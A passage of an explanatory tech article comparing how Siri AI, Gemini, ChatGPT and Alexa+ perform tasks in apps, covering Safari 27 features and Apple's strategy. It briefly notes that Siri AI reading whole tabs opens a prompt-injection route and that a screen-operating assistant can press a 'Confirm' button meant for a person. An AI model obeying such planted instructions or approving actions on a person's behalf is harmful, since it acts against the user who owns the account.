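|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Installed apps whose developers declared the action | Companies that run a suitable server | Most apps and sites the assistant can open and sign in to |
| Speed | Usually one call to the app | Usually one or two calls to the server | Many small steps |
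| Permission | The phone enforces its lock, and the app can require confirmation | The customer links her account, and the server limits what the assistant may do | The assistant can do nearly anything the signed-in account allows |
| Likely error | Choosing the taxi app instead of the delivery app | Changing the wrong one of two orders | Changing the wrong address field |

The method in the last column is the slowest and probably the least reliable. If the change took 12 steps of four seconds each, it would take 48 seconds. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, about one attempt in nine would fail. The assistant can also press a "Confirm" button that the company meant for a person, so the assistant's maker has to add its own check.

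For this task, a declared action is best if the company has written one, because the order is already on the customer's lock screen. If she is at a computer, a connector may be just as good. If the company has built neither, only an assistant that can operate the app or website can help her.

### Where the rivals fit

Google's system for Android is the closest to Apple's. Its AppFunctions, introduced with Android 16 in 2025, let an app declare functions that an authorised assistant can find and call on the phone. Google compares them to MCP tools in its documentation.

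Google also has a fallback for apps that declare no actions. In February 2026 it described a system in which Gemini operates an app's screen while the user watches or does something else. Velasco's DoorDash order in June, which took Gemini more than two minutes, appears to have used this method, since a declared action should have been much faster. Apple has announced no such fallback for Siri AI.

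OpenAI doesn't make a phone operating system, so it relies on connectors. Companies use MCP to build apps for ChatGPT and can show a small interface, such as a map, inside the conversation. But a connector can do only what the company allows. As 爱范儿 pointed out in November, ChatGPT sends customers to Uber's app to finish a booking. Uber therefore keeps the final screen, where it can also sell extras.

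OpenAI has also offered products that operate software on screen. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, works in a browser on OpenAI's computers, and Codex can operate programs on a Mac. In July 2026, Viticci named ChatGPT Work as OpenAI's product for long-running tasks, alongside Anthropic's Claude Cowork and an agent from Google. Users can leave a job running in these products, which Siri AI doesn't yet allow.

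Amazon's Alexa+ mostly runs on speakers and displays in the home, which don't hold a person's phone apps. Amazon therefore gives companies tools to connect their servers to Alexa+. For companies with only a website, another tool lets Alexa+ navigate the site. A customer could ask Alexa+ to change a delivery address, but only if the delivery company had signed up.

| Assistant | Main routes | Release and availability |
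|---|---|---|
| Siri AI | Declared actions | Public beta since September 2026, except in China and on iPhones and iPads in the EU; custom actions still in testing |
| Gemini on Android | Declared functions and screen operation | Screen operation began in early 2026 as a preview for selected apps on a few Samsung and Google phones in the United States and South Korea |
| ChatGPT | Connectors and screen operation | Apps opened in October 2025, at first outside the EU; the 2025 agent was for paying subscribers |
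| Alexa+ | Connectors and some websites | Open to everyone in the United States since February 2026, with other countries following in stages |

Some of these dates are from early 2026 or before, so availability may have widened since.

All three rivals have a large potential audience. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, Google reported about 750 million monthly Gemini app users early in 2026, and Amazon had sold 600 million Alexa devices by February 2025. These figures measure different things, so they can't be compared with each other, and they include many people who have never asked an assistant to order anything. The tiny number of orders Uber gets from outside assistants is a better guide to how often people use connectors for errands.

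The European Commission requires Google to open Android apps to rival assistants. Once Google does, ChatGPT could use the actions that apps declare on Android phones in Europe, while still lacking them on iPhones in the United States.

### What Siri AI can do in Safari

A web browser is the obvious place for Apple to add a fallback, because nearly every delivery company has a website. In the 27.3 betas, Siri AI can read the whole content of every open tab in Safari, whereas before it could read only what was on the screen, according to Six Colors' *Safari update brings vertical tabs, adaptive dark mode, AI integration* (2026).

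It can also manage the browser. A user can ask it to put all the cooking tabs in a group, sort several Amazon product pages by price, or close them. It can add pages to the Reading List and clear the browsing history for one site or all of them.

Siri AI still can't act where no app has declared an action. The new abilities are actions that Safari declares, and they work on tabs and history. Six Colors describes no way for Siri AI to press a button on a page or fill in a form. If the customer has the delivery company's tracking page open, Siri AI could find the courier's arrival time far down the page, but it couldn't type in the new address.

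Reading whole pages also creates another route for prompt injection, because a hostile instruction at the bottom of a forgotten tab can now reach the model even if the user never scrolled that far.

Safari 27, released in September, has two other features that come closer to acting on the web. PiunikaWeb (2026) lists automated password changes and Notify Me, which alerts the user when a page changes. Changing a password alters an account on someone else's website, so Apple seems willing to automate a narrow task there. Notify Me keeps working after the user has moved on, so it could tell the customer that the noodles are back on the menu, but she would still have to order them herself.

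Mendes (2026) reports in *Here's what’s new with Safari 27 for developers, including MCP support* that Safari 27 also supports MCP. This feature is for web developers and doesn't connect Siri AI to the delivery company. Apple's November announcement offers companies only App Intents.

Apple released the third developer beta on 30 November. The beta fixed a privacy bug in Siri AI, according to Gizchina's *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here, and iPhone Duo Owners Win Big* (2026), which expects the finished version in mid-December. Customers should therefore get the Safari features this month, well before they can use custom actions in App Store apps.

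### Apple's case that Siri need not win on intelligence

Apple's executives made the case for their approach in a series of interviews this autumn. In a TIME profile quoted by Heer (2026) in *Here’s to the Normal Ones*, they contend that Apple is building a modest, personal and private form of AI that will help ordinary people, while its rivals dazzle what marketing chief Greg Joswiak calls Silicon Valley's "lunatic fringe". Tom's Guide's *Apple says Siri doesn't need to beat ChatGPT* takes Ternus to mean that Siri doesn't have to be the most intelligent AI.

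Ternus was less combative with Wired. "We don't want to ship AI for AI's sake," he said, according to Blake (2026), in *Apple’s New CEO Isn’t Worried About Siri Falling Behind on AI*. He added that people shouldn't have to think about whether AI or ordinary software did the work. In June, Joswiak had similarly told an interviewer that iPhone owners shouldn't need to become "prompt experts" (MacRumors, 2026).

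This is a fair answer to anyone who wants Siri AI to write software as Claude Code does. It is a much weaker answer to Google and Amazon, whose assistants order food and book cars, because those are ordinary tasks.

Ternus also told TIME that even if another company builds superintelligence, people will still want to talk to it on Apple devices. He may be right, but that would protect iPhone sales rather than Siri AI. An app maker spending the winter on intents needs people to use Siri AI itself, because the other company's assistant couldn't call the delivery app's actions unless Apple changed its rules.

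### Viticci's argument for starting small

In July, Viticci offered a more detailed defence in MacStories. He argues that Apple starts with a product for ordinary consumers and improves it until it also suits power users, so features "trickle up". By this reasoning, a weak first version is part of Apple's method. He thinks Siri AI will probably be a massive success and a serious threat to ChatGPT among its free users.

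Viticci argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have better models but don't control the operating system, so Siri AI can do more on an iPhone with a model that is only good enough. For example, it can set several timers from one command and read out notifications. But he writes that Apple's models feel like models from two years ago, and he couldn't replace Codex with Siri AI in his own work.

The November opening, which extended Siri AI to more apps two months after its release, fits Viticci's prediction well. Six Colors quotes him as now "very confident" that Apple is building a Siri agent for iOS 28. On Apple's usual schedule, iOS 28 would appear in June 2027 and reach customers that September.

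Still, it is hard to tell a deliberate slow start from an ordinary delay. Snell writes in Six Colors that Apple "lost two years" but is pleased to see urgency now. The original Siri is also a problem for Viticci's argument, because it too began as a simple product for everyone, and Apple had to replace it after nearly 15 years.

Ternus reportedly wants an agentic Siri soon, which creates a similar problem for Apple's public argument. If Chawake is right, Apple is less relaxed about its rivals than its executives sounded in October. Even a carefully released agent would need some of what the "lunatic fringe" already has.

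### Restraint and its critics

Hardawar (2026) approved of Apple's caution more simply because the company concentrated on usable features while its peers promoted agents. *I'm Glad Apple Isn't Hyping Up Agentic AI (Yet)* appeared in Engadget three days after Apple announced Siri AI and three months before the public release, so Hardawar was judging Apple's presentation. That judgement has held up reasonably well. Customers have so far shown little interest in letting agents order food or cars, and a company that had promised them an agent in June would have had little to show for it by November.

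The "yet" in the title matters, because Apple has since begun to promise some of this itself.

Sceptics think Apple is presenting a weakness as a choice. Popa (2026), in *Apple's ideal AI device turns out to be the iPhone*, describes how Ternus built anticipation for the perfect AI device at his first keynote, then revealed that it was the phone Apple already sells. Popa thinks the real new hardware was a smaller Echo Show, Amazon's smart display. Wheatley criticised the software, complaining that Siri AI was already stale when it arrived.

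Viticci's own facts support a stronger sceptical argument. If Apple's advantage is access to apps, it lasts only until rivals have a good substitute. Connectors already provide one for apps whose makers cooperate, and operating the screen provides a slower one for many other apps. Screen operation should become faster and more reliable as models improve, without any work from app makers. Apple, meanwhile, has to persuade thousands of companies to declare actions, and then needs a capable model to choose among those actions.

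This argument is persuasive on a computer, where an agent can open almost any site or program, but weaker on an iPhone, where Apple doesn't let one app operate another. A rival can run a browser on its own servers, but the customer has to sign in there, and that browser can't read the courier update on her lock screen. Apple's access should remain valuable for some time for errands that start on the phone.

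### The facts in dispute

Most of these disagreements are about facts that nobody has published, such as how often Siri AI fails because its model is too weak rather than because it lacks the right action or data. Apple's executives and Viticci assume that a good-enough model with better access will satisfy most people. Sceptics expect the model to be the problem. Apple could test this by running the same requests, such as changes of address, through its own model and a leading one, with the same declared actions. If the leading model completed only a few more of them, Apple would be right not to worry much about the gap between the models.

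It is also uncertain whether people want agents to run their errands. If they don't, Hardawar's approval looks wise and Wheatley's criticism matters less. Uber's numbers fit Hardawar's view for now, but custom actions will be a better test in spring.

Apple also needs to know what share of user requests declared actions will cover by, say, the end of 2027. A count of participating apps won't measure this, since one popular delivery service may matter more than a thousand small apps. If the share is high, Siri AI won't need to operate the screen. Gemini's ability to operate apps that haven't declared any actions will look much more useful if large companies hold back.
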